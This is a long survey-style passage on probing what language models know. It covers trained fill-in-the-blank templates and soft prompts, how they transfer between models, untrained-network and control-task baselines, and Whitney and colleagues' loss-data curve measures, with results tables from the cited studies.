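The vectors can start as random values or as the embeddings of the words in a hand-written template. In the citizenship template "[X] is [MASK] citizen", for example, the embeddings of "is" and "citizen" are the starting points for the vectors before and after the gap.

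This freedom weakens one argument for templates, that they can hold little information of their own. Five vectors have 3,840 adjustable numbers per relation, which can encode far more than five words can, though a classifier with 150 possible answers would have many more adjustable numbers. People also can no longer read the template.

Zhong and colleagues compared the methods on BERT-base. The last column covers the harder version of T-REx, without the facts that names give away.

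| Template | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% | 31.1% | 21.8% |
| LPAQA, single template | 65.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% |
| AutoPrompt, five triggers | 58.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 31.3% |
| OptiPrompt, five vectors, random start | 49.6% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 47.6% | 37.5% |
| OptiPrompt, ten vectors, random start | 60.7% | 53.2% | 39.2% | 48.1% | 37.9% |
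| OptiPrompt, hand-written start | 59.6% | 54.1% | 40.1% | 48.6% | 38.4% |

OptiPrompt's best score was 48.6%, compared with 31.1% for the hand-written templates. But OptiPrompt also got some right answers from a network with random weights, so Zhong and colleagues didn't conclude from the higher score that BERT encodes that many more facts.

On one-to-one relations, which here link countries and regions to their capitals, the hand-written templates did best, at 68.0%. OptiPrompt reached 59.6% when it started from the hand-written templates, 60.7% from a random start with ten vectors, and 49.6% from a random start with five. Zhong and colleagues suggest that very few templates work well for capitals and that the search has trouble finding them. That could explain the 49.6%, but the version that started from the hand-written templates ended 8.4 points below them on the test facts, so training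 must have moved it away from good templates. One possible reason is that subjects in these relations hardly ever share an answer, so making a common answer more likely doesn't improve accuracy.

Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, developed a similar method independently and called the results soft prompts. They illustrate the idea with the template "[X] performed until his death in [MASK]". This suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt, who was a woman and didn't perform. Adjusting the vectors for "performed" and "his" could make the template less specific about occupation and gender. A second template containing "painted" could also help, so they trained a weighted mixture of soft templates for each relation:

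$$p(y \mid x, r) = \sum_{t} p(t \mid r) \, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid t, x)$$

Here $p(t \mid r)$ is the learned weight of template $t$. Unlike LPAQA's ensemble, the mixture averages the probabilities themselves, not their logarithms.

The mixture reached 50.7% on BERT-base. Most of the gain comes from the vectors. On BERT-large, training only the weights raised the score from 39.4% to 40.0%, while training only the vectors raised it to 50.7%. The starting words hardly mattered, since a mixture that began with random vectors went from 0.7% to 48.1% on BERT-base. Qin and Eisner concluded that language models "know more than we realized". However, when they divided the facts so that no test answer had appeared in training, the template could no longer benefit from having learned which answers were common, and the gain over LPAQA's templates on BERT-base shrank from 16.6 points to 4.1.

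A template, whether of words or vectors, is the same for every subject in a relation. In *BERTese* (Haviv, Berant and Globerson, 2021), a second copy of BERT rewrites each prompt before the original BERT answers it. The rewriter is trained to produce prompts that lead to correct answers and stay close to real tokens. The score rose from 31.1% to 38.3%. Some of the successful changes, such as replacing "was" with "is" or removing the exclamation mark from "yahoo!", would make no difference to a human reader. Others are easier to understand, such as replacing "airfield" with the more common "airport". But the rewriter is a whole network trained on example facts, so Shin and colleagues' objection to classifier probes applies more strongly to it than to any template.

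### Whether the templates work on other models

If the best template for one model were also the best for others, researchers would only have to find it once. LPAQA's ensembles transfer fairly well between models. BERT-large scored 42.2% with weights learned on BERT-base and 43.9% with its own, while BERT-base scored 40.1% with BERT-large's weights and 39.6% with its own. The loss was larger for ERNIE, a relative of BERT with added information about named entities, which scored 40.5% with BERT's weights and 43.8% with its own. Only the weights in these tests are specific to a model, because the candidate templates are ordinary phrases that don't come from the model.

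AutoPrompt's templates depend much more on the model. Rakotonirina and colleagues generated templates for each of 15 models and tested them on the other models, using only facts whose answers were single tokens in every model's vocabulary. On these facts, always giving a relation's most common answer scores 26.9%.

| Model under test | Hand-written | Its own AutoPrompt templates | BERT-base's templates | T5-large's templates |
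|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 20.8% |
| BERT-large | 35.8% | 49.5% | 47.0% | 26.4% |
| DistilBERT | 6.8% | 29.8% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6% | 44.1% | 37.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0% | 15.4% | 18.3% | 13.1% |
| T5-large | 28.2% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 22.0% | 32.6% | 26.9% | 18.9% |

Templates generated for BERT-base lose few points on BERT-large but many more on DistilBERT and T5-large, a model that reads a whole input and then writes an output. They still beat the hand-written templates on most models in the table. Templates generated for T5-large do not beat the hand-written ones on most models, and on BERT-base they score 14 points lower, so a template tailored to one model can work worse on another than a hand-written template does.

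Rakotonirina and colleagues tried to make the templates more general by having one model generate the candidate words and another select among them. With BERT-base generating and T5-large selecting, the average rose from 26.9% to 29.5%. T5-large itself scored 44.5%, higher than with its own templates. Other pairs did worse, and the average was 16.0% when T5-large generated and GPT-2-medium selected.

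They suspected that invented words such as "slalomgraphers" were part of the problem, since each model splits them into different tokens. The successful pair did use a higher share of real English words than BERT-base alone, 86% against 82%. But BERT-base paired with GPT-2-medium used 89% and transferred no better than BERT-base alone, so using more real words isn't enough to improve transfer.

Soft templates hardly transfer between models. Vectors generated for BERT-base scored 2.3% on RoBERTa-base and almost zero on GPT-2. A position in one model's embedding space has no fixed meaning in another's, and many models use vectors of a different length. Replacing each vector with the nearest real word doesn't help, since it cut BERT-base's own score from 48.3% to 1.2%. The exceptions are compressed models whose embeddings started as copies of the original's. For example, RoBERTa-base's vectors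 scored 39.9% on DistilRoBERTa.

*RLPrompt* (2022), a method that finds templates by trial and reward, reports that templates found on smaller models work as well or better on larger ones, while those found on larger models do much worse on smaller ones. This agrees with Rakotonirina and colleagues' finding that templates from larger models lose more accuracy when used on other models. But *RLPrompt* also found good transfer between masked and left-to-right models, which Rakotonirina and colleagues did not. The tasks may explain the difference. A template for changing the sentiment of a sentence only has to indicate what to do, whereas a template for a fact has to convey a particular relation, such as being someone's employer.

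### Comparing one model with another

Researchers often use fill-in-the-blank scores to rank models, but this is difficult because a shared set of templates favours whichever model it suits best. In the transfer study, BERT-base scores 18 points higher than T5-large when both use BERT-base's templates, but 21 points lower when both use T5-large's. LPAQA's weights have a similar but smaller effect, as ERNIE leads BERT by 0.9 points with BERT's weights and by 4.3 with ERNIE's.

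Comparing models seems fairer when each has its own templates, though the result also depends on how well the template search worked for each model. Shin and colleagues did this for BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, using only facts whose answers were single tokens for both. BERT scored 45.2% and RoBERTa 40.0%. This surprised them because RoBERTa is larger and newer, and its training text included the same sources as BERT's plus a great deal of web text.

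They denied that the result shows RoBERTa knows less. If these scores are lower bounds, BERT knows at least 45.2% of these facts and RoBERTa at least 40.0%, so RoBERTa could still know more. They also noticed that RoBERTa's templates contained more irrelevant words, which might mean the search worked less well. Their examples partly support this. For a person's field of work, RoBERTa's template was "[X] 1830 dissertation applying mathsucci [MASK]", and it scored 0.2% where BERT's scored 15.0%. But RoBERTa's template for musical instruments, which is also strange and includes the word "Trump", scored 44.4%, slightly more than BERT's 42.7%.

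Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with several methods and added ALBERT, another masked model. The last row shows the result of fine-tuning, which here means training all of a model's weights on the example facts.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 30.6% | 32.2% | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| LPAQA templates | 35.6% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 29.8% |
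| AutoPrompt templates | 44.6% | 44.5% | 38.6% | 33.2% |
| OptiPrompt templates | 50.8% | 52.7% | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 51.9% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.8% |

RoBERTa scores 8.6 points below BERT-large with hand-written templates, 5.9 below with AutoPrompt and 2.6 below after fine-tuning. ALBERT scores higher than RoBERTa with hand-written templates, lower with AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, and slightly higher after fine-tuning, so no method gives a neutral ranking of the two.

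BERT-large's lead over RoBERTa is more robust because it appears in every row. Zhong and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa and ALBERT may store fewer facts because they trained on a wider variety of text. That would fit a test built from Wikipedia, which made up most of BERT's training text. But the fine-tuning row is a reason for caution, because RoBERTa trails by the least there and fine-tuning gives a model the most opportunity to learn from the examples.

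### Left-to-right models and the decline of the method

On GPT-2 XL, AutoPrompt's templates did worse than the hand-written ones, but OptiPrompt scored 47.8%, so the low AutoPrompt score doesn't show that left-to-right models have no use for trained templates. Both methods worked on OPT-1.3b, where Kervadec and colleagues report 28.8% for hand-written templates, 46.1% for AutoPrompt and 58.0% for OptiPrompt. However, they kept only the relations on which every method had a template that scored above 10%.

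They also looked at which units inside OPT the templates activate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between two templates of the same kind was 33 to 66, but it was only 13 to 26 between a human-written and a machine-generated template, or between a template of words and one of vectors. The model seems to process machine-generated templates differently from English sentences, so a high score with such a template is a poor guide to what the model would answer if asked in English. This doesn't show that the answers came from the example facts, since a model could retrieve the same stored fact in two different ways.

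Interest in using such templates to extract facts has since declined. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, call this goal "somewhat obsolete" because newer models respond so much better to natural language. Attackers can still use machine-generated prompts to get past a model's safety training, but Rakotonirina and colleagues think it matters more that such prompts work at all, because this suggests that researchers are missing something basic about how models process language. The team could shorten 73% of these prompts for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model without changing the output, and removed 2.6 of the ten tokens on average. Some of the odd words in an automatically generated template may therefore be there only because the search had to fill a fixed number of positions.

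## Zhang and Bowman's objection that an untrained network nearly passes

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) measured how much a classifier probe can learn on its own. Shin and colleagues later preferred templates because of the risk of such learning. Zhang and Bowman studied probes for grammar, not templates, but their result shows how a trained probe can succeed even if the model has not learned the property. This is relevant to templates fitted to example facts, because they are trained too.

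### The experiment

Zhang and Bowman wanted to know which training task teaches a network the most grammar. Their networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector, the hidden state, after each word. They trained separate LSTMs on language modelling, English-to-German translation, skip-thought (predicting the neighbouring sentences) and autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence). The training text came from the same collection for every task, in sets of 1 to 63 million sentences (at most 5 million for translation). The best language models were bidirectional, with one network reading from the left and another from the right. For comparison, Zhang and Bowman included untrained LSTMs with random weights.

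They froze each network and trained a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to label a word from the network's hidden state at that word. One test used 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb. The other used 1,327 "supertags" from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which specify what a word must combine with to form a larger phrase. In "she was running the office", for example, the supertag of "running" specifies an object on its right and a subject on its left. Supertags depend more on the rest of the sentence than part-of-speech tags do.

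The labelled text was about 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Zhang and Bowman also trained classifiers on only 10% or 1% of the training sentences, and 1% is about 400 sentences. Their simplest baseline ignores context and gives each word the tag it had most often in the classifier's training data. These are the best results for any hidden layer:

| | Part of speech, all data | 10% | 1% | Supertags, all data | 10% | 1% |
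|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best bidirectional language model | 97.0% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Untrained network | 93.8% | 90.6% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| Each word's most common tag | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 68.3% | 62.3% |

When the classifier was trained on all its data, the untrained network trailed the best language model by only about 3 points on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. It beat every autoencoder on both tests. On supertags it also beat the left-to-right language models, which reached 84.9% after training on 63 million sentences, although those models could not use the words to the right.

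The comparison looks even worse for the probe if we subtract what can be predicted from the word alone. On parts of speech, the language model beat the most-common-tag baseline by 7.1 points, and the untrained network beat it by 3.9. On supertags, the gains were 21.5 and 13.8 points. On both tasks, more than half of the apparent benefit of reading the sentence was available without training the network.

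With 1% of the classifier data, the language model lost 2.2 points on parts of speech and the untrained network lost 19.3. Zhang and Bowman report that the untrained network fell below every trained model and below the most-common-tag baseline, though on supertags it was only 0.3 points below the baseline. Their full tables contain one near-exception, a skip-thought network trained on 1 million sentences, whose hidden states gave 73.2% on parts of speech.

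### How random weights can help a classifier

An LSTM with random weights still combines each word with the words around it, so its hidden state for "run" after "the" differs from its hidden state for "run" after "they". Neither vector marks the word as a noun or a verb. But the network combines words in the same arbitrary way every time, so a classifier with enough labelled examples can learn which vectors go with nouns and which with verbs.

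Zhang and Bowman suggested that this happened, and that their classifiers had memorised configurations of neighbouring words along with their tags. Four hundred sentences contain too few configurations for memorisation to work on new text. Engineers use the same effect on purpose in "reservoir computing", where they leave a recurrent network random and train only the part that reads its output.

When the word vectors that enter the LSTM were random, the classifier scored about 90% on parts of speech, the same as the baseline of guessing each word's most common tag. It had in effect learned a dictionary that matched each word's random vector to a tag.

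To test their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a hidden state. In "I love NLP", for example, a classifier might have to identify "I", the word two places earlier, from the hidden state for "NLP". The classifiers chose from about 1,000 words of moderate frequency. They did better with hidden states from the untrained networks than with those from any trained network.

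This fits the explanation, since the untrained networks preserved the information that a memorising classifier would need. Better memorisation also can't account for the trained networks' higher scores on tags, because neighbouring words were harder to recover from them. But the test doesn't show that the classifiers used the neighbouring words, and some of a trained network's 97% may still come from memorisation.

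The untrained baseline also cast doubt on a claim about where networks store grammar. Earlier work had found that the first layer of a translation network predicts parts of speech better than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in untrained networks (about 94% versus 90%), so it may come from the architecture rather than from training.

### What the result leaves standing

Zhang and Bowman still concluded that the networks learn some grammar, and that language modelling teaches them more of it than translation does. A bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences scored 96.4% on parts of speech and 92.5% on supertags. The best translation network, trained on 5 million sentences, scored 96.0% and 92.2%, and the best skip-thought network, trained on 63 million, scored 95.6% and 90.3%. All these networks were tested with the same kind of classifier and the same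 labelled data, so the probe's own learning is a poor explanation for the ranking.

Zhang and Bowman propose comparing the trained network with an untrained one and repeating the test with less classifier data. This keeps researchers from reading a score of 97% as a measure of what the network learned, but it doesn't supply a replacement figure. On parts of speech, the benefit of training is 3.2 points with all the classifier data and 20.3 points with 1% of it, and there is no basis in the experiment for choosing one over the other. Whitney and colleagues later made this dependence on the amount of data a separate objection.

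### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and changed the labels instead. For each part-of-speech test they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" drew the tag for a verb, every "dog" in the text became a verb, whatever the sentence. The network can't have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them afterwards. A probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

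$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, like Zhang and Bowman's, got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 4.5 points. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, got 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

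Most of that capacity was unnecessary. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real tags barely changed, at 97.2%, while accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6%. Dropout, which disables random units during training and is the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

They also tested an untrained LSTM, which received ELMo's trained word vectors as input:

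| | Linear probe, real tags | Linear probe, random tags | Selectivity | Larger probe, real tags | Larger probe, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer was no more accurate than one on the untrained LSTM. But the random tags were much harder to learn from ELMo's second layer, which means that words were harder to identify from it. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe must therefore have relied on something ELMo had learned about grammar. This agrees with Zhang and Bowman's finding that training makes words harder to recover.

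The near-pass is also partly specific to part-of-speech tags, which can usually be determined from the word alone. When the task was to find the word on which another word depends grammatically, a simple probe scored 79.9% on the untrained LSTM and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object to using control tasks for it. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in a control task, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since memorisation is part of knowing a language.

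Pimentel and colleagues' deeper objection is that Hewitt and Liang pose a false dichotomy when they ask whether the network encodes grammar or the probe has learned the task. If we ask only how much information the vectors carry about the tags (their mutual information), the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. But they point out that BERT's vectors can't carry more information about grammar than the sentence does, so a perfect probe would teach us about English rather than about BERT. I think this strengthens the case for a baseline whenever the claim is that a network has learned something, because the information was already in the text.

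Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing a network's vectors with a simplified version, such as one vector per word regardless of context. According to Belinkov, Zhu and Rudzicz later found this comparison almost equivalent to control tasks, both in theory and in practice. Belinkov also points out that random tags for words make sense as a control when the property belongs to words, but it is less clear what the control should be for a property of whole sentences.

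Li, Cotterell and Sachan (*Probing via Prompting*, 2022) found a problem with the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. They tested GPT-2 with two classifiers and with a learned prefix, which works much like an OptiPrompt template but comes before the input. They repeated the tests on a GPT-2 with random weights.

| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
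|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Classifier with a hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear classifier | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Accuracy on random tags is better understood as depending on both the probe and the network. If it depended only on the probe, it would be the same for both networks, but for the prefix it fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of ELMo's layers already relied on such differences.

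The two checks rank the probes in opposite orders. Selectivity makes the prefix the worst of the three, while the untrained baseline makes it the best, since its 13.1% is barely more than the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag. Li and colleagues prefer the untrained baseline. Their results also show that untrained networks don't always come close to passing. The better classifier reached only 47.9% on the untrained GPT-2, compared with 93.8% on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM. The cause isn't clear, because the architectures differ and Li and colleagues trained their probes for only one pass through the data.

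A high selectivity score is therefore not proof on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, presents a high score as a sign that a network "genuinely encodes the target property". But the untrained LSTM in Hewitt and Liang's study had a selectivity of 20.6 with a linear probe, even though its own layers had learned nothing. The trained word vectors it took as input probably explain much of that score.

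### The baseline on newer models

Researchers now apply the untrained baseline to probes for facts as well as grammar. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about which class an animal belongs to. They measured success by the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. All four probes scored 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only between 0.50 and 0.58 when the model's weights were replaced with random ones.

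Here the untrained network clearly fails, perhaps because it is hard to predict whether a statement is true from its individual words. The result is good evidence that the probes depend on something Llama learned. It is weaker evidence that the probes detect truth, because Llama could also have learned which animals and classes tend to appear together.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the baseline into a significance test. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The proposed test repeats a probing experiment on $B$ randomised copies of the network and counts how many do at least as well as the trained one:

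$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised copies that match or beat the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

In a comparison of trained BERT-base with 100 randomly initialized copies, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but the trained network did not differ significantly from the random ones at any layer. For part-of-speech tags, it differed significantly only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

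Results of this kind depend on which weights the tester randomises. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers on top of the trained word vectors lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Randomising the word vectors too would have made geographic information they already contained look as if it came from the model's layers.

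Other measurements can also stay high when a model's weights are randomised. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies this control to four models that process images and text. Random weights cut their accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 64–88% to 12–24%, close to chance. The paper also measures how closely two sets of internal vectors align, with a maximum score of 1. When the input was noise, random weights lowered this score only from 0.75–0.99 to 0.62–0.74. Training raised the score in every model, but the untrained models already reached most of the trained value.

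Control tasks are now used beyond words, which partly answers Belinkov's concern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the scale Bao and colleagues used.

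Some controls with random labels are less demanding. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes sorting activations into three "evidence states" scored 69–91% with real labels and about 33% with shuffled ones, on models including Qwen3.5-27B. But shuffling labels across examples removes any pattern that could carry over to new examples, so even a probe with unlimited memory would score at chance. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by assigning each word a random tag and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared, which leaves a pattern that a probe can memorise and reuse.

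Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on what language models know about syntax. Probing studies of bidirectional models such as BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, and they link the drop to Belinkov's criticisms. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported finding the grammatical information they looked for, with little difference between easy and hard kinds of grammar. The kind of grammar made a clear difference when researchers tested what models do with sentences. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe is not a reliable measure of how well a model represents grammar or whether the model uses it.

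## Whitney and colleagues' objection that results depend on the amount of probe data

In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the size of the apparent benefit of training a network depended on how many labelled sentences the probe had. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object more generally that common ways of scoring a probe can favour one network when the probe has few examples and another when it has many.

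Whitney and colleagues study representations, the vectors a network computes from its input, which may be text or images. They train probes to find which of several representations makes a task easiest to learn. They do not test fill-in-the-blank templates, so any lesson for templates is an inference from their work.

### The loss-data curve

To compare the existing measures, Whitney and colleagues plot a probe's error against the number of labelled examples used to train it. They call this the loss-data curve. Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, and others had drawn similar curves before. The height of the curve at $n$ examples is

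$$L(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat{p}_n(y \mid \phi(x))\right]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the representation of an input $x$, $y$ is the correct label and $\hat{p}_n$ is a probe trained on $n$ examples. The average is over new inputs and random choices of the $n$ training examples. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.1 means the probe typically gives the correct label a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%.

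These invented losses for two representations, A and B, show how the curve works. The "area" is the sum of the losses so far.

| Labelled examples ($n$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Loss with B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Area for A | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
| Area for B | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.95 |

A is useful from the first example but soon stops improving. B starts badly and ends up much better.

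The simplest measure is validation loss, the height of the curve at whatever $n$ the researcher has. Probing studies usually report accuracy instead, but the same argument applies to accuracy at $n$ examples.

Mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues proposed as the proper target of probing, is the amount by which the representation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(\phi(X); Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \phi(X))$$

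$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the representation, and $H(Y \mid \phi(X))$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With unlimited data, the loss of a sufficiently flexible probe falls to $H(Y \mid \phi(X))$. Mutual information therefore corresponds to the level at which the curve flattens out.

The third measure, description length, is the area under the curve up to $n$. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain it as the cost of sending a message. A sender knows all the labels, and a receiver has only the representations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and a label to which their shared probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. In the version known as the online code, the sender transmits a first small block of labels with no help from a probe. Both sides then train identical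 probes on that block and use the predictions to encode the next block more cheaply. They retrain after each block until they have covered the whole dataset. Averaged over datasets, the total cost is approximately

$$\text{description length} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(i)$$

A representation from which a probe learns quickly has a low total, even if a slower one reaches the same accuracy in the end.

### Why description length looked like a solution

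Voita and Titov proposed description length to remedy the problems with accuracy that Zhang and Bowman, and Hewitt and Liang, had found. They saw cutting the probe's training data or shrinking the probe as indirect ways to measure the "amount of effort" needed to reach a given accuracy. Description length measures that effort together with the quality of the final probe.

Voita and Titov compared description length with accuracy by repeating Hewitt and Liang's test with real and random part-of-speech tags. On ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context, a large probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encoded the random tags better. But transmitting the real tags took 173 kilobits and transmitting the random ones took 302, because the probe needed far more examples to learn the random tags. Across ten probe designs tested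 on these vectors, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion in eight cases and description length in none.

Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones. Replacing ELMo's upper layers with random weights lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but it raised the description length from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Later theory supports the idea that the online code measures effort. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the code's excess length is an upper bound on the description length of the trained network. Researchers still use such probes, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Whitney and colleagues object that the researcher has to stop adding up the area under the curve somewhere, and the stopping point can determine the result. They do not dispute that the area contains useful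 information.

### How the ranking can flip

A has the smaller area with three examples (1.35 against 1.8), but B has the smaller area with five (1.95 against 2.15), even though the representations haven't changed. The ranking by validation loss also flips, but earlier, since B already has the lower loss at $n = 3$. A researcher with three or four examples would therefore get opposite answers from the two measures.

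Whitney and colleagues give a mathematical example in which this must happen. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and a hidden rule picks out some of the positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of the picked positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rule gives a three-bit string label 1 when exactly one of its first and third bits is 1, and a learner has to work out which positions count. The string 100 has label 1, so the first position counts. The string 110 also has label 1, so the second position doesn't count, because otherwise the two 1s would cancel out. The string 011 has label 1 too, and only the third position can account for that. After these three examples, the learner knows the rule and will make no more mistakes.

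The strings can be represented in two ways. One is the correct label, except that a random error flips it in a fixed share of cases, for example 10%. The other is the string itself. With the noisy label, a learner is right 90% of the time from the start and can never do better. With the string, a learner needs $d$ examples that each add new information, and until then it can do little better than guess. If $d$ is 100, even 90 such examples settle the label of only one new string in 1,024. But with 110 random examples the learner will almost certainly have worked out the rule and will be right every time, so the string is the better representation only when there is enough data.

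This example depends on a learner that solves the training examples as a system of equations. Neural networks trained in the usual way have great difficulty learning rules of this kind, so the string might look useless with an ordinary probe at any realistic $n$.

### What mutual information leaves out

Rankings by mutual information don't flip as the amount of data changes, because mutual information considers only the case of unlimited data. In the parity example, it always favours the string. But according to Whitney and colleagues, it ignores how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message about an enemy's plan has high mutual information with the plan, even if no computer could break the code. Mutual information also can't explain why anyone would use a trained network, since the raw input always carries at least as much information as the network's vectors.

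Pimentel and colleagues, who made the last point about BERT, largely accept this. They did not look for a rigorous measure of "ease of extraction" themselves, but they recommend that future work do so.

Pimentel and colleagues' experiments also show that, in practice, results depend on the amount of data. They estimated how much more information about parts of speech BERT's vectors carry than fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. In theory the difference can't be negative, because a BERT vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. Yet the estimate was slightly negative in six of eleven languages, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data for the probes. An estimate of mutual information from a finite dataset is another point on the loss-data curve.

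Another objection is that all three measures always produce a ranking, even when no representation is any good. At $n = 1$ in the invented example, both probes are poor, but each measure that can be computed still ranks A higher. Whitney and colleagues argue that a researcher should first state what loss would count as solving the task, then withhold judgement if no probe has reached it.

### Fixing the loss instead of the data

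The two measures that Whitney and colleagues propose begin with such a threshold, the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The first is $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, the smallest number of examples with which the probe reaches the tolerance:

$$\varepsilon\text{SC} = \min\{\, n : L(n) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The other is surplus description length, which adds up only the part of each loss that lies above the tolerance:

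$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon)$$

On a graph, sample complexity is the point where the curve crosses a horizontal line at height $\varepsilon$, and surplus description length is the area between the curve and that line. Surplus description length is an infinite sum, but if more data never makes the probe worse, every term after the crossing is zero, so further examples don't change the result. Ordinary description length keeps growing as examples are added if the labels are not perfectly predictable.

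With a tolerance of 0.2, B crosses the line at $n = 4$, where its loss is 0.1. Its surplus is

$$(0.9 - 0.2) + (0.6 - 0.2) + (0.3 - 0.2) = 1.2$$

A's loss is still 0.4 after five examples, so the researcher can conclude only that A needs more than five examples and has a surplus of at least 1.15 (0.3 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2).

Sample complexity already ranks B first, because B needs four examples and A needs more than five. Surplus description length doesn't rank them yet, because the lower bound on A's surplus is below B's surplus of 1.2. If A's loss dropped below the tolerance at the sixth example, A would have the smaller surplus. If the loss stayed at 0.4, A's surplus would rise to at least 1.35 and B would rank first.

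### The experiments

Whitney and colleagues then checked whether rankings flip on real data. Their first task was recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. They compared the raw pixels with vectors from two networks. One had learned to classify photographs in another standard set, CIFAR-10. The other was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which had learned to compress each MNIST image into eight numbers and reconstruct it. For each representation, they trained probes on up to 50,000 images, with eight random repetitions at each size. They set the tolerance at 0.1.

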